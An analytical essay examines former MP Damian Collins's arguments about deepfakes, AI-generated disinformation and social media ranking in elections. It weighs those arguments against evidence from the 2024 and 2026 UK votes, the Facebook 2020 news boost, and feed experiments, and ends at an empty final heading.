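# Damian Collins on generative AI, deepfakes and disinformation in elections

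## Who Damian Collins is and what he has said about AI

Damian Collins is a British Conservative politician who was MP for Folkestone and Hythe from 2010 to 2024. From about 2017 his main subject was the spread of false information on social media, and he contributed to the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates social media companies. Since 2023 he has also spoken and written about artificial intelligence. He argues, roughly, that social media companies already promote falsehoods because falsehoods hold people's attention, that hostile governments and conspiracy movements exploit this, and that AI adds to the problem.

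### Generative AI, deepfakes and disinformation

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Developers train it on huge collections of existing work so that it can produce similar material. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Collins gave the example of a system that learns from every track the Beatles recorded and then composes new songs in their style. Eight in ten UK children and two thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

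Synthetic media means images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI, whether or not they meant to deceive anybody. For example, a film studio produces synthetic media when it uses AI to make an actor look thirty years younger. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. PoliticsHome's *MPs racing to tackle AI deepfakes* describes a Facebook video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to defect to a rival party, Reform UK, though he had not.

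Disinformation is false information that someone spreads deliberately. If the person sharing it doesn't intend to mislead, it is called misinformation, so the Freeman video could be disinformation when its maker posted it and misinformation when a fooled voter shared it. Neither requires AI. A typed lie can also be disinformation, and most of what Collins investigated as an MP was of this kind.

Collins also uses "AI" to refer to the tools that recommend posts on social media. In the February 2023 debate he gave these recommendations as one of the best live examples of AI at work. The tools learn what people like and how long they look at it, then push more of it at them. They choose among existing posts rather than generating new ones. When they show a post to more people than would otherwise see it, that is algorithmic amplification, and Collins was complaining about it years before anyone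 could make a fake video by typing a sentence. His warnings about AI may therefore refer to recommendation tools as well as generative AI.

### From the "fake news" inquiry to the Online Safety Act

Collins chaired the Commons culture committee from October 2016, with a break for the 2017 election, until 6 November 2019, the end date given in UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career*. The committee was a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinised the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which at the time covered internet policy as well as museums and football. As a select committee, it could call witnesses and publish recommendations, but it could not make law.

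Under Collins the committee opened an inquiry into "fake news", following allegations that Russia had interfered in the 2016 US presidential election. The inquiry grew when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had obtained personal data on millions of Facebook users, and people feared that campaigns could use such data to aim advertisements at voters they had profiled individually. *Who can you trust?*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes other concerns from those years. There was evidence that automated "bot" accounts had spread false stories during the 2016 US election and the 2017 British one, and a British parliamentary committee traced Russian use of bots in foreign elections back to 2014. The briefing treats deepfakes as the more recent concern.

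In November 2018 Collins brought members of other countries' parliaments to Westminster as the International Grand Committee to discuss disinformation and data privacy. His own committee's final report, published in February 2019, called for legal liabilities that would oblige technology companies to act against harmful or illegal content on their sites. From March 2019 until the parliament ended that November, he also chaired a sub-committee on disinformation.

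The government published its own plan, the Online Harms White Paper, in April 2019. Collins's committee added to the pressure for the white paper and the later Act, but other people also shaped the design. Sir Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary who produced the white paper, described its origins in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript of evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. He credited the law professor Lorna Woods and her collaborator Will Perrin with persuading him to base the law on a duty of care, a general obligation on companies to look after their users. The alternative was a list of dos and don'ts, which Wright thought would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

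Collins made a larger contribution as chair of the joint committee of MPs and peers that examined the draft Online Safety Bill before the government formally introduced it. He became chair on 27 July 2021. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal company documents, gave evidence to the committee. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) records a debate in which Labour's Lucy Powell said Haugen had cited many examples of Facebook's algorithms making things worse. Powell also complained that the government had disregarded the joint committee's advice to regulate the companies' systems instead of focusing on types of content.

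He was then briefly in charge of the Bill as junior minister for technology and the digital economy, serving from 8 July to 27 October 2022 under Boris Johnson and then Liz Truss. The Bill became law a year after he left the job. In December 2022 he sat as a backbencher on the committee that re-examined some of its clauses. He ceased to be an MP when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and he lost his seat to Labour at the election that July.

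The Online Safety Act places safety duties on search services and on services where users share content, such as Facebook or TikTok. Companies must assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and describes its job as making sure that companies have effective systems to protect their users. Most false political claims break no criminal law, so the duties on illegal content do not cover them. Parliament also did not design the Act mainly for chatbots and image generators. In July 2025 the Commons science committee called the Act "already out of date" because it failed to deal adequately with generative AI. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports both this criticism and the government's resistance to reform.

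### His present work and interests

Collins now leads the public policy practice at Geradin Partners, a law firm that specialises in competition cases and the regulation of technology companies. MyData's *Damian Collins*, a conference biography, gives his title as senior advisor. When he joined, The Global Legal Post's *Geradin Partners makes double partner hire in Brussels* said he would help clients with the Online Safety Act, the EU's Digital Markets Act, and policy on data, online copyright and AI. He also writes about these subjects for newspapers.

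Geradin Partners acts for the claimants in two collective actions against Google before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, the UK court for competition cases. Both are "opt-out" claims, in which one representative sues for a whole class of people or businesses, except those that choose to leave.

One of them seeks £1.04 billion for UK app developers. According to XXIV's *The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejects Google's application*, the claim alleges that Google shut out rival ways of distributing Android apps and so could charge developers excessive commission. The tribunal certified it in 2025, and in June 2026 Fountain Court's *Tribunal refuses Google's application to vary certification* (2026) reported that Google had failed to get the order changed. The other claim is on behalf of advertisers. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Or Brook Class Representative Limited v Alphabet Inc* (2026)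 names Geradin Partners as one of two firms instructing the claimant's barristers, and Willkie's *UK tribunal certifies £5 billion class action against Google* (2026) puts the estimated damages at about £5 billion. The firm does this kind of work regularly, and Chambers' *Damien Geradin* (2026), an entry in a guide to lawyers, ranks its founder on the strength of such cases against technology companies.

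Collins's job may affect how readers judge his views. His employer earns money by arguing that Google has too much power, and he is paid to guide companies through rules of the kind he wants Parliament to extend. However, the lawsuits concern commissions and advertising prices, not whether deepfakes sway voters, and he advises on policy rather than litigation. His unpaid or part-time roles have a similar slant. He sits on the boards of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for social media companies to act on hate and falsehood, and Orbis Business Intelligence, a private intelligence firm co-founded by Christopher Steele, the former British spy who compiled a dossier on Donald Trump and Russia. He also has a fellowship in media, technology and democracy at McGill University in Canada.

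However, Collins held these opinions before he took the job. While he was still an MP, he told the Commons in a debate on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill that the Google and Apple app stores were "actual monopolies", which is close to what his firm's clients now allege in court. It would be unfair to suggest that he holds his views because of who pays him. But he is an advocate with a stake in the outcome, and his factual claims need checking like any other advocate's.

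### What he has said since 2023

The first two items took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs discuss a subject without voting on it. *The New World* is a British weekly formerly called *The New European*, and *The Mace* is a magazine for people who work in public affairs.

- 1 February 2023, Westminster Hall: creators should have a say in whether AI developers use their work.
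- 16 January 2024, Westminster Hall, in Parallel Parliament's *Online Filter Bubbles* (2024): platforms should answer for the falsehoods they promote.
- Winter of 2024–25, podcast, The New World's *Damian Collins on the future of British Conservatives and social media*: an interview on online harm and Elon Musk.
- February 2025, *The New World*, *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?*: nobody should be able to use AI to break the law.
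- First half of 2025, on The New World's *Damian Collins* page, *Britain must not sell out Online Safety for tariff scraps*: regulation is not an attack on free speech.
- Spring 2025, *The New World*, *We can't give AI everything for free*: AI developers should disclose the sources of their training data.
- Summer 2025, *The New World*, *Trump goes all in on AI*: Silicon Valley's view of AI is far from Europe's.
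- 12 March 2026, *The Mace*, *Digital Confidential*: technology giants must be accountable as AI "turbocharges" social media.
- 3 November 2026, evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee: Ofcom interprets its powers over illegal content too narrowly.

Collins says surprisingly little about deepfakes in this record. He returns more steadily to copyright, and when he talks about AI at length it is often on behalf of musicians and publishers. The 2025 articles also respond to events in American politics. At the Paris summit, world leaders committed to cutting AI regulation, as Context's *AI summit* (2025) reported, and Collins took particular notice of a speech by the US vice president, JD Vance, that mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Five months later, Trump launched his own programme, which Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) dates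 to 23 July. Collins was defending the basic idea of regulating technology companies at a time when the British government seemed to him to be wavering.

### An argument older than generative AI

In 2018 and 2019 Collins and his committee were mainly worried about Russian influence and targeted advertising. In the January 2024 speech, he said that five or six years earlier the main concern had been networks run by Russia and Iran, but that the same thing was now happening inside Western societies. He gave the example of the pandemic, when conspiracy movements such as QAnon persuaded people that vaccines were unsafe. In March 2020 he had co-founded Infotagion, a service for checking claims about COVID-19.

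Collins was also already criticising the platforms by then. In *Digital Confidential*, a column prompted by the storming of the US Capitol, he complained that they amplified "a constant drumbeat of false and harmful messaging" (Collins, 2021). The column does not mention generative AI; ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology famous, came out more than a year and a half later.

Collins's position on deepfakes also dates from this period. In September 2019 his committee said that the malicious creation and distribution of deepfake videos should count as harmful content under the planned online safety law. In February 2020 Collins argued that platforms should have to remove deepfake films released maliciously during an election campaign and stop them from spreading. This showed some foresight, because a convincing deepfake still took some skill to make in 2019.

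When generative AI arrived, Collins already had an argument he could apply to it, as his January 2024 speech shows. He gave the speech at the start of a year in which, he noted, half the world would be voting, and he warned of "a level of technical sophistication that we have not seen before". Yet he never used the word "deepfake", and he mentioned AI by name only once, to say that platforms should be wary of letting it churn out generic copies of real journalism. Nearly all the rest of the speech was about which posts the platforms choose to promote. His remedy was legal liability for the companies, which his committee had proposed in 2019.

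This continuity strengthens Collins's case, which does not depend on AI being unprecedented and would still hold if deepfakes turned out to matter less than people feared. The risk is that he has carried over a remedy designed for recommendation systems, which pick from posts that other people have written, on a service that one company fully controls. An image generator makes the post itself, and the person who asked for it may then publish it somewhere that the generator's developer has no connection to.

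## Deepfakes and the threat to elections

### The warning, step by step

In the January 2024 speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Collins said that trust in the news and information citizens get is essential to their job of choosing who runs the country every four or five years. In July 2025, he similarly wrote that democracy relies on citizens receiving accurate information so that they can make informed decisions.

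Collins said the Russian and Iranian networks of the late 2010s wanted people to lose faith in their courts, suspect that their elections were rigged and disbelieve the news. This aim is broader and more damaging than getting voters to believe one particular lie, because people who distrust all three have no agreed way to settle who won an election. Domestic conspiracy networks, he said, now have the same effect. He cited the previous day's vote by Iowa Republicans on their presidential candidate. The American press was reporting that 60% of them thought the 2020 election had been stolen.

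In the last step, Collins said that new tools would make the attack more sophisticated in 2024 than ever before, but he did not say which tools or how much difference they would make. His Iowa example doesn't support this claim, because the stolen-election story took hold before anyone could generate a convincing video on request. The first two steps can still be true if the third turns out to be weak.

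Collins has said little in public about deepfakes by name. His clearest statements date from 2019 and 2020 and concern malicious films released during a campaign. His January 2024 speech and his 2025 columns on the Paris summit and Trump's AI plan do not use the word. In the Paris column he called disinformation a weapon of hostile foreign states, and in the later one he worried about automated accounts. The phrase "a new threat to democracy" came from another Conservative MP, Simon Clarke, after a fake recording of the Labour leader Keir Starmer circulated in 2023. Collins gave a general warning about sophisticated falsehoods and did not predict that a deepfake would decide an election, so the evidence on deepfakes tests only the general warning.

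### What researchers found in 2024

Before the general election, BCS, the professional body for computing, surveyed people who work in technology. It later told a parliamentary inquiry that 65% of them thought AI-generated audio and video could influence the outcome. The usual fear was that a single convincing fake, released a few days before the vote, would destroy a candidate's reputation.

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, monitored published reports of how people used AI during the campaign. Sam Stockwell, a researcher there, gave MPs the results in a session recorded in the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Modernising Elections* (2026). The institute found 16 cases over the whole campaign in which deepfakes or other AI-made disinformation went viral. In a separate poll, about 6% of voters could recall seeing a specific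 political deepfake.

Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to another committee in January 2025, reported no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He explained that there was little of this material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers. The people who consumed deepfakes also often agreed with the message already, he said, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions and won over few undecided voters.

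That is evidence against the idea that 2024 would be the year of the deepfake, but "no conclusive evidence" is a cautious phrase, and the count of 16 includes only cases that went viral and that somebody noticed. BCS pointed out that deepfakes also travel through encrypted messaging apps, where outsiders can't count them. People also can't recall seeing a deepfake if they took it for a real video, which weakens the 6% figure. Florence Eshalomi, who chairs the committee, told Stockwell that her staff had to tell her one post was fake. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, cites a 2024 Ofcom survey in which 46% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake.

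Stockwell told the MPs that millions of people can watch and like a fake without changing their attitudes or their votes, partly because they see so much other material during the weeks of a campaign.

Some of the harm was unrelated to votes. People made deepfake pornography of female politicians, several of whom said it distressed them, and Stockwell thinks more of it could discourage women from standing for office. Ordinary campaigners can suffer too. Martin, in *What Can British Politics Do To Stop AI-Generated Disinformation?*, describes a video from spring 2024 that appeared to show Cheryl Bennett, a teacher canvassing for Labour in the West Midlands, using a racial slur. A candidate for regional mayor shared the video, and the police later said it had been doctored.

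Collins was more accurate about who would be responsible, as the institute found both of the groups he had named. Networks linked to the Russian state put xenophobic AI images on Facebook pages aimed at British voters, while domestic users made deepfakes of politicians to troll their opponents. The Russian work was not always sophisticated. One fake news article for British readers accidentally included the instructions given to the chatbot, among them a reminder that Russia is good and Ukraine is bad.

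### The Freeman and Connolly videos

The two best-known cases since then both date from 2025, and both involve a politician appearing to announce something about their own career.

In October of that year, the fake video of George Freeman announcing his defection to Reform UK reached thousands of his constituents and, by his estimate, tens of thousands of people elsewhere. The story was believable because, as Full Fact noted in *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake*, another Conservative MP, Danny Kruger, had joined the party in September. Full Fact also noted that the clip had background music, which can hide flaws in fake audio. Freeman wrote that he put out a statement at once, and people then asked whether that was fake too. When he asked Meta, Facebook's owner, to take the video down, the company told him it did not break its rules. He still did not know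 whether a local prankster or a political opponent had made it.

No general election was near, so the Freeman video is little evidence of how deepfakes affect votes. It does show that a backbencher without a high national profile can be a target, and that a prompt, truthful denial may not end the confusion.

During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, somebody circulated a deepfake of the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was cancelled. The video urged her supporters not to vote. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, raised the case at the Conservative Party conference in October 2026 and said a similar fake in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes".

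That was a forecast, and the Irish result does not confirm it, because Connolly won. The result alone doesn't show how many of her supporters stayed at home. But one of Stockwell's reasons for calm doesn't apply to her case. He found that deepfakes mostly reached people who already agreed with them, which limits a fake designed to change minds. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn doesn't need to change anyone's opinion of her. It works best on her most loyal supporters, if they believe it long enough to miss the vote.

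Stockwell has also suggested that smaller contests may be more exposed than general elections. Voters in local races may be more open-minded about the candidates, fewer fact-checkers are watching, and a few hundred people staying at home can matter a great deal in a council ward.

### The elections of May 2026

The Electoral Commission, which regulates elections and political finance in the UK, ran a pilot for the local elections of May 2026. AI software scanned social media posts for deepfakes, and staff checked whatever it flagged. Rangarajan said the software scanned about three million posts and flagged 147, of which staff judged ten really misleading. The Commission referred those ten to the social media companies or the police, and he said they had no great effect.

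Stockwell had given MPs a lower total in May, 900,000 posts, but the same count of ten concerning ones. He was passing on the Commission's analysis less than two weeks after the vote, so the chief executive's later figure is probably more accurate. The proportion is tiny on either total, at one post in 90,000 or one in 300,000.

The Commission, however, was looking for material that could damage the running of the election, such as false information about how to vote, so the ten are not a count of all the political fakery online that month. It does not rule on arguments between candidates, and much of what worried other observers would not have qualified.

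Marianna Spring, who investigates social media for the BBC, told the same committee that she had traced AI-generated videos of shoppers complaining about halal meat and of protesters at supposedly patriotic events. The videos drew a lot of attention around the local elections, but they had been circulating for months. They are not deepfakes in the strict sense, since the people in them do not exist. Some of the makers lived in Sri Lanka, Vietnam and the Maldives. A few had political aims, others thought the videos were funny, and others wanted to make money from clicks.

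The last group fits neither of Collins's categories because it is foreign but does not work for a foreign state. It is not new. In *The Misinfo Election*, an article from autumn 2023, Phillips recalls the Macedonian teenagers who ran "fake news" sites during the 2016 American election because angry Americans were a good source of advertising income.

Spring also reported that quite a few people commenting on these videos wrote that they knew the footage was AI and agreed with it anyway. A more realistic fake would make no difference to them, which counts against the view that realism is the main danger. Other people told her that "decline porn", a genre of video that makes British cities look more run-down than they are, had affected how they voted in the local elections. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of an effect on votes, but it comes from conversations with selected voters,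 not a representative survey, and some decline porn doesn't involve AI.

Experts who spoke to PoliticsHome before the May elections had become less concerned about a single viral deepfake than about a flood of synthetic content. The scale of online video helps explain why. One group of channels had published more than 56,000 videos and drawn almost 1.2 billion views in 2025 alone. Sixteen viral cases in a six-week campaign is a small number by comparison, but it measures something different. The "drip, drip, drip" described in the spring is also closer to the slow loss of trust that Collins warned about than a single devastating fake would be. This gradual effect is much harder to test, because trust in politics can fall for many reasons and nobody has isolated AI's contribution.

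### A fake two days before polling

A single fake released late in a campaign remains a risk, and it is the one the Electoral Commission is preparing for. The Commission is developing its pilot into a permanent warning system, which would alert candidates to a significant deepfake within three hours of its appearance. Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election shows why the timing matters. Taylor Wessing describes how fake audio appeared two days before the vote, during a 48-hour moratorium on election news. In one clip, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to be planning to rig the ballot, and in another, to raise the price of beer. Fact-checkers quickly exposed the clips, but some people believed them anyway.

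If something similar happened in Britain, an anonymous account might post a video 48 hours before the polls open, showing a candidate in a close seat saying she is standing down.

If the Commission's system works as planned, its software detects the post, a member of staff reviews it, and the candidate is told by 10am. Rangarajan chose three hours because that is roughly how long a post takes to go viral, so the warning may arrive when the video is already spreading fast. The candidate would get no warning if the video spread only through private messages, because the software scans social media posts and presumably can't access those messages.

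The candidate can respond within minutes by filming a denial, ringing the local paper and asking her party to spread the word. She has one advantage over Šimečka, because the officials running the poll can confirm that her name is still on the ballot paper. But some people may take her denial for another fake, as some did with Freeman's statement.

Only the platform can quickly stop most people from seeing the video, and she cannot count on it to do so. Meta refused Freeman's request. X declined to remove the fake Starmer recording because, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it said it could not prove the clip was fake. Whether the law obliges a platform to act depends on what the video contains.

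Fact-checkers might publish that afternoon. A claim that a candidate has withdrawn is easy to check, but a secret recording of a private conversation may take days, and Phillips warned that a late fake might not be debunked before the vote. The government can help to coordinate, and in 2024 it set up an election cell to do so. Parallel Parliament's *Campaigns* (2024) says the cell brings together teams from across government to respond to risks including deepfakes. The police can look for whoever made the video, but Rangarajan expects that to take weeks or months, if it is possible at all. He therefore calls the Commission's approach "perpetrator neutral", meaning that it first warns the target, whoever is responsible.

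So by Tuesday evening the candidate could have a denial, an official confirmation and perhaps a fact-check, and she would have all of Wednesday to publicise them. That is a much better position than in 2024. Some voters might still see the video and never see the correction, and Full Fact has warned that corrections may not catch up in the last days of a campaign. If the same video appeared on Wednesday night, she would have almost no useful time left to respond.

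Even Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, is not sure that the Commission should run the system. He said that other bodies might do large-scale monitoring better, as long as the Commission could use the results. Somebody will also have to keep the system ready between elections, because a British general election can come at short notice.

### Dismissing real recordings

Deepfakes can also protect a politician who has done something wrong. Suppose a journalist obtains a real recording of a minister taking a bribe. Twenty years ago, the minister might have said his words were taken out of context, but he could hardly have claimed the voice was somebody else's. Now he can say the recording was generated by AI. He only has to give his supporters a reason to doubt what they heard, not prove it was fake, and every well-known deepfake makes the excuse more plausible. This is often called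 the "liar's dividend".

The tactic works because it is hard to prove that a recording is either fake or genuine. In the Starmer case, Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing at his staff is genuine* could not establish whether somebody had generated the clip with AI, edited it or hired an impersonator. The clip had no identifiable background noise, and nobody in it mentioned a name that a reporter could follow up. Labour's denial was credible because two Conservatives, Clarke and the security minister Tom Tugendhat, also said the clip was fake. Without such support from opponents, a politician would have only his own word, and he could issue the same denial if the recording were real.

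There is good evidence of the doubt this excuse depends on. The Turing researchers found commenters asking how they could know whether political content was real, and some stayed unsure even after fact-checkers had exposed a fake. In 2024 people accused a real candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received abuse over it. People also disbelieved Freeman's denial, although it was true.

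There is less evidence that politicians have benefited from calling genuine recordings fake. None of these British cases involves somebody who escaped the consequences of a recording that way, and a successful escape would be hard to identify because the public would never learn that the recording was real. In 2023 Phillips was worried that people might stop believing real things, and he thought overreaction to AI could cause this as easily as AI itself. Stockwell likewise cautioned MPs that too much negative speculation could damage confidence in election results. This is a problem for anyone who campaigns on the subject, including Collins, because people who constantly hear about convincing fakes may be more likely to believe a false claim that a real recording is fake.

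## How algorithms spread falsehoods, and what AI adds

Most of what Collins says about social media applies equally to written lies and deepfakes. His main concern is how many people a platform shows a lie to, and why.

### The right to speak and the right to be promoted

In the January 2024 speech in Parallel Parliament, Collins said that freedom of speech is "not the same as the right actively to be promoted to millions". Suppose a man tells his forty followers that a vaccine contains microchips. He is free to say it, but if the platform then shows the post to two million strangers, that is the company's decision, and Collins thinks the company should answer for it.

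Social media companies choose which posts to distribute, even though they don't write them. Collins therefore rejected as a false question the old argument about whether Facebook is a publisher, responsible for its content as a newspaper is, or only a platform that carries other people's words.

Collins's distinction between a right to speak and a right to promotion lets him call for regulation without asking anybody to delete lawful opinions. It is harder to apply in practice, because a feed has to put something at the top, and even sorting posts by time favours whoever posted last. A right to speak also means little on a platform that shows your posts to nobody. Collins has complained about this himself, writing in an April 2025 article for The New World that dissenting opinions on Elon Musk's platform, X, are "either marginalised or buried in hate and bile". But under his own distinction,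 Musk's critics have no right to promotion either. Collins could reply that he wants companies to account for how they rank posts, whoever benefits, and most of what he has said fits that reading.

### From attention to advertising

Collins says the companies promote content to hold people's attention, increase engagement and earn more from advertising. A platform records what each user watches, likes and shares. It uses those records to predict which posts the user will respond to, and ranks those highest. The user stays longer and sees more advertisements. If people respond more to falsehoods than to duller, truer posts, this process spreads falsehoods even if nobody at the company prefers them.

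Facebook has confirmed part of this. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021) explains that in late 2019 the company began to phase out, for posts about politics and social issues, ranking models that raised posts it expected people to reshare and engage with. Guy Rosen was the Facebook vice president in charge of this work. The company probably would not have dropped the models for politics if they were harmless there.

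But the Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, told a Commons inquiry that platforms remove lawful but offensive posts partly because advertisers don't want to appear beside them. The business model therefore gives a company reasons both to spread inflammatory material and to suppress it, and only evidence from real feeds can show which reasons are stronger.

Collins also contrasts social media with broadcasting. A television channel shows everyone the same programme, and regulators required balance when there were few channels. He called social media "the ultimate narrowcast media", because the platform selects different posts for each person. He doubts that broadcasting rules on balance would work there. He said that a man who watches services by the unionist preacher Ian Paisley on YouTube should not get a prompt to try the conference of Sinn Féin, the Irish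 republican party. Collins accepts feeds that reflect a person's tastes, but objects when the platform pushes conspiracy theories and fake news.

Narrowcasting also makes his complaint hard to check, because only the company can see what it showed each of its millions of users, whereas anyone can watch what the BBC broadcast last night.

Even a feed with no ranking would give a distorted picture of public opinion, because the posts themselves are unrepresentative. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that 10% of users produce more than 90% of political content online.

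### Facebook's news boost in 2020

Collins's main example comes from the 2020 US presidential election. He said the platforms agreed under pressure to favour trusted news sources and downgrade "civic groups", which reduced disinformation but also engagement. After the election, he said, Facebook reversed the change and conspiracy theorists "were allowed to run riot again", which contributed to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

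Much of that is right. Facebook gave publishers an internal score for "news ecosystem quality", which normally had only a small influence on the feed. Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize 'authoritative' news outlets* says that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed to give it more weight in the days after the vote. According to a New York Times report, reprinted as Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*, the change brought more Facebook traffic to CNN, NPR and the Times itself, and less to the partisan sites Breitbart and Occupy Democrats. When some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, managers told them it was never meant to be permanent.

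*Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a staff draft that the congressional January 6th Committee did not publish, gives the most exact dates. Facebook launched the boost on 7 November, four days after polling day, began to wind it down on 1 December and ended it on 10 December. The boost therefore lasted about a month and played no part in the campaign.

Facebook used the term "civic groups" for groups that discussed politics, but Collins wrongly described them as groups of friends and family. By one of Facebook's measures, a group was civic if more than a tenth of the posts people had viewed there in the past week were political. Facebook stopped recommending such groups on 20 October and never reversed that decision.

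He has better support for the claim that the change reduced disinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used data from Meta on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. The researchers think changes to the ranking were the likely cause. But Facebook made 63 emergency changes around the election, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the news boost.

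Collins gave no figure for the loss of engagement. The nearest one comes from Twitter, which had encouraged users to add a comment before sharing someone else's post. Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation* says sharing fell by 20%, and Twitter then brought back the one-click retweet. That was a different change on a different platform, but it shows a company temporarily giving up engagement.

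### Whether the reversal contributed to the Capitol attack

"Stop the Steal" was the movement that claimed Donald Trump had really won. Its first Facebook group appeared on 4 November and had 361,292 members when Facebook removed it less than 23 hours later. By the end of the month there were 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them. All of this happened before Facebook began to wind down the news boost, so the wind-down can't explain how the movement grew.

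Ranking may not explain it either. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, several of the committee's investigators later said that Facebook's recommendation algorithm did not cause the groups' growth. A small number of organisers had invited huge numbers of people. According to the January 6th Committee draft, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations.

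Facebook's decision to lift its limit on how many invitations one person could send in a day fits Collins's story better. It lifted the limit on 16 December, three weeks before the attack. An internal assessment found that lower limits cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29%, and that the limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the original Stop the Steal group on its first day. It found no significant effect on the outcomes staff cared about most. In February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups, because they were slowing growth.

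That request resembles the charge made by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, whom the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) quotes as saying that the company turned its safety measures off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". The investigators had expected to find that profit drove the decisions in 2020, but they found little direct evidence of it. Staff who wanted stronger action more often met political objections, because managers feared angering the American right. This counts against Collins's explanation that the companies promote falsehoods for advertising revenue, though employees told the New York Times that executives had blocked other measures for both commercial and political reasons.

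Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one set of measures, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them. He also pointed out many of the measures stayed in place until the inauguration. But Facebook brought several others back after the attack, including the news boost on 13 January, so it evidently thought they were of some use.

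Collins called the reversal only "a contributing factor", a claim that is almost impossible to disprove. False claims about the election may well have reached more people in the five weeks without the boost. But the 24% fall is an average over four months, so it doesn't measure what happened in those weeks alone, and nobody has shown that the change in ranking led anyone to go to Washington. The example is much better evidence that Facebook could reduce the spread of unreliable news when it wanted to.

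### Experiments that changed people's feeds

An experiment can test the effect of ranking more directly by giving similar people different feeds. Guess and colleagues ran the best-known one with Meta from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and published it in *Science* in 2023. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. The researchers randomly chose some of them to see the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

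People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Collins's view that ranking holds attention. But they also saw more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which counts against the view that ranking is the main reason people see falsehoods. After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in political polarisation or political knowledge.

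Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had introduced its emergency changes in the middle of the experiment. The ranked feed in the study therefore had less untrustworthy content than usual, and the normal version might have done worse. This matters, but it probably doesn't reverse the result. If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content by 24%, reversing that cut for the whole experiment would still leave the ranked feed with about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

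Later work on X gives Collins more support. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which almost 5,000 American users had either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because users kept following the activists they had found through the algorithm. If so, a platform that corrects its ranking late may not reverse the effects on its users.

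In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used software to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, without needing X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the software moved them up or down. This changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, a small effect, though the experiment was brief.

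These two studies support Collins's claim that a platform's choices can affect political attitudes. However, they measured the effects of conservative and hostile posts, which aren't necessarily false. People may also see less false material than he implies. *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* (Reissman, 2024) reports University of Pennsylvania research that found misinformation less pervasive than pundits and the press suggest. The Free Speech Union cites an estimate that it makes up about 0.1% of the British population's news diet. Such an average can hide a few people who see a great deal of misinformation, and the first Stop the Steal group would hardly have changed it.

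Platforms also keep changing their feeds, and the research published in *Science* in 2023 described a version of Facebook that no longer existed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed more than five million posts by 40 news organisations and found that reactions to them fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Low-quality news sources lost the most. When Facebook relaxed its approach in 2025, reactions to news recovered, especially for the low-quality sources. Reactions are only a proxy for what people saw, but these findings strongly support Collins's point that the companies can change what spreads.

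### What AI adds

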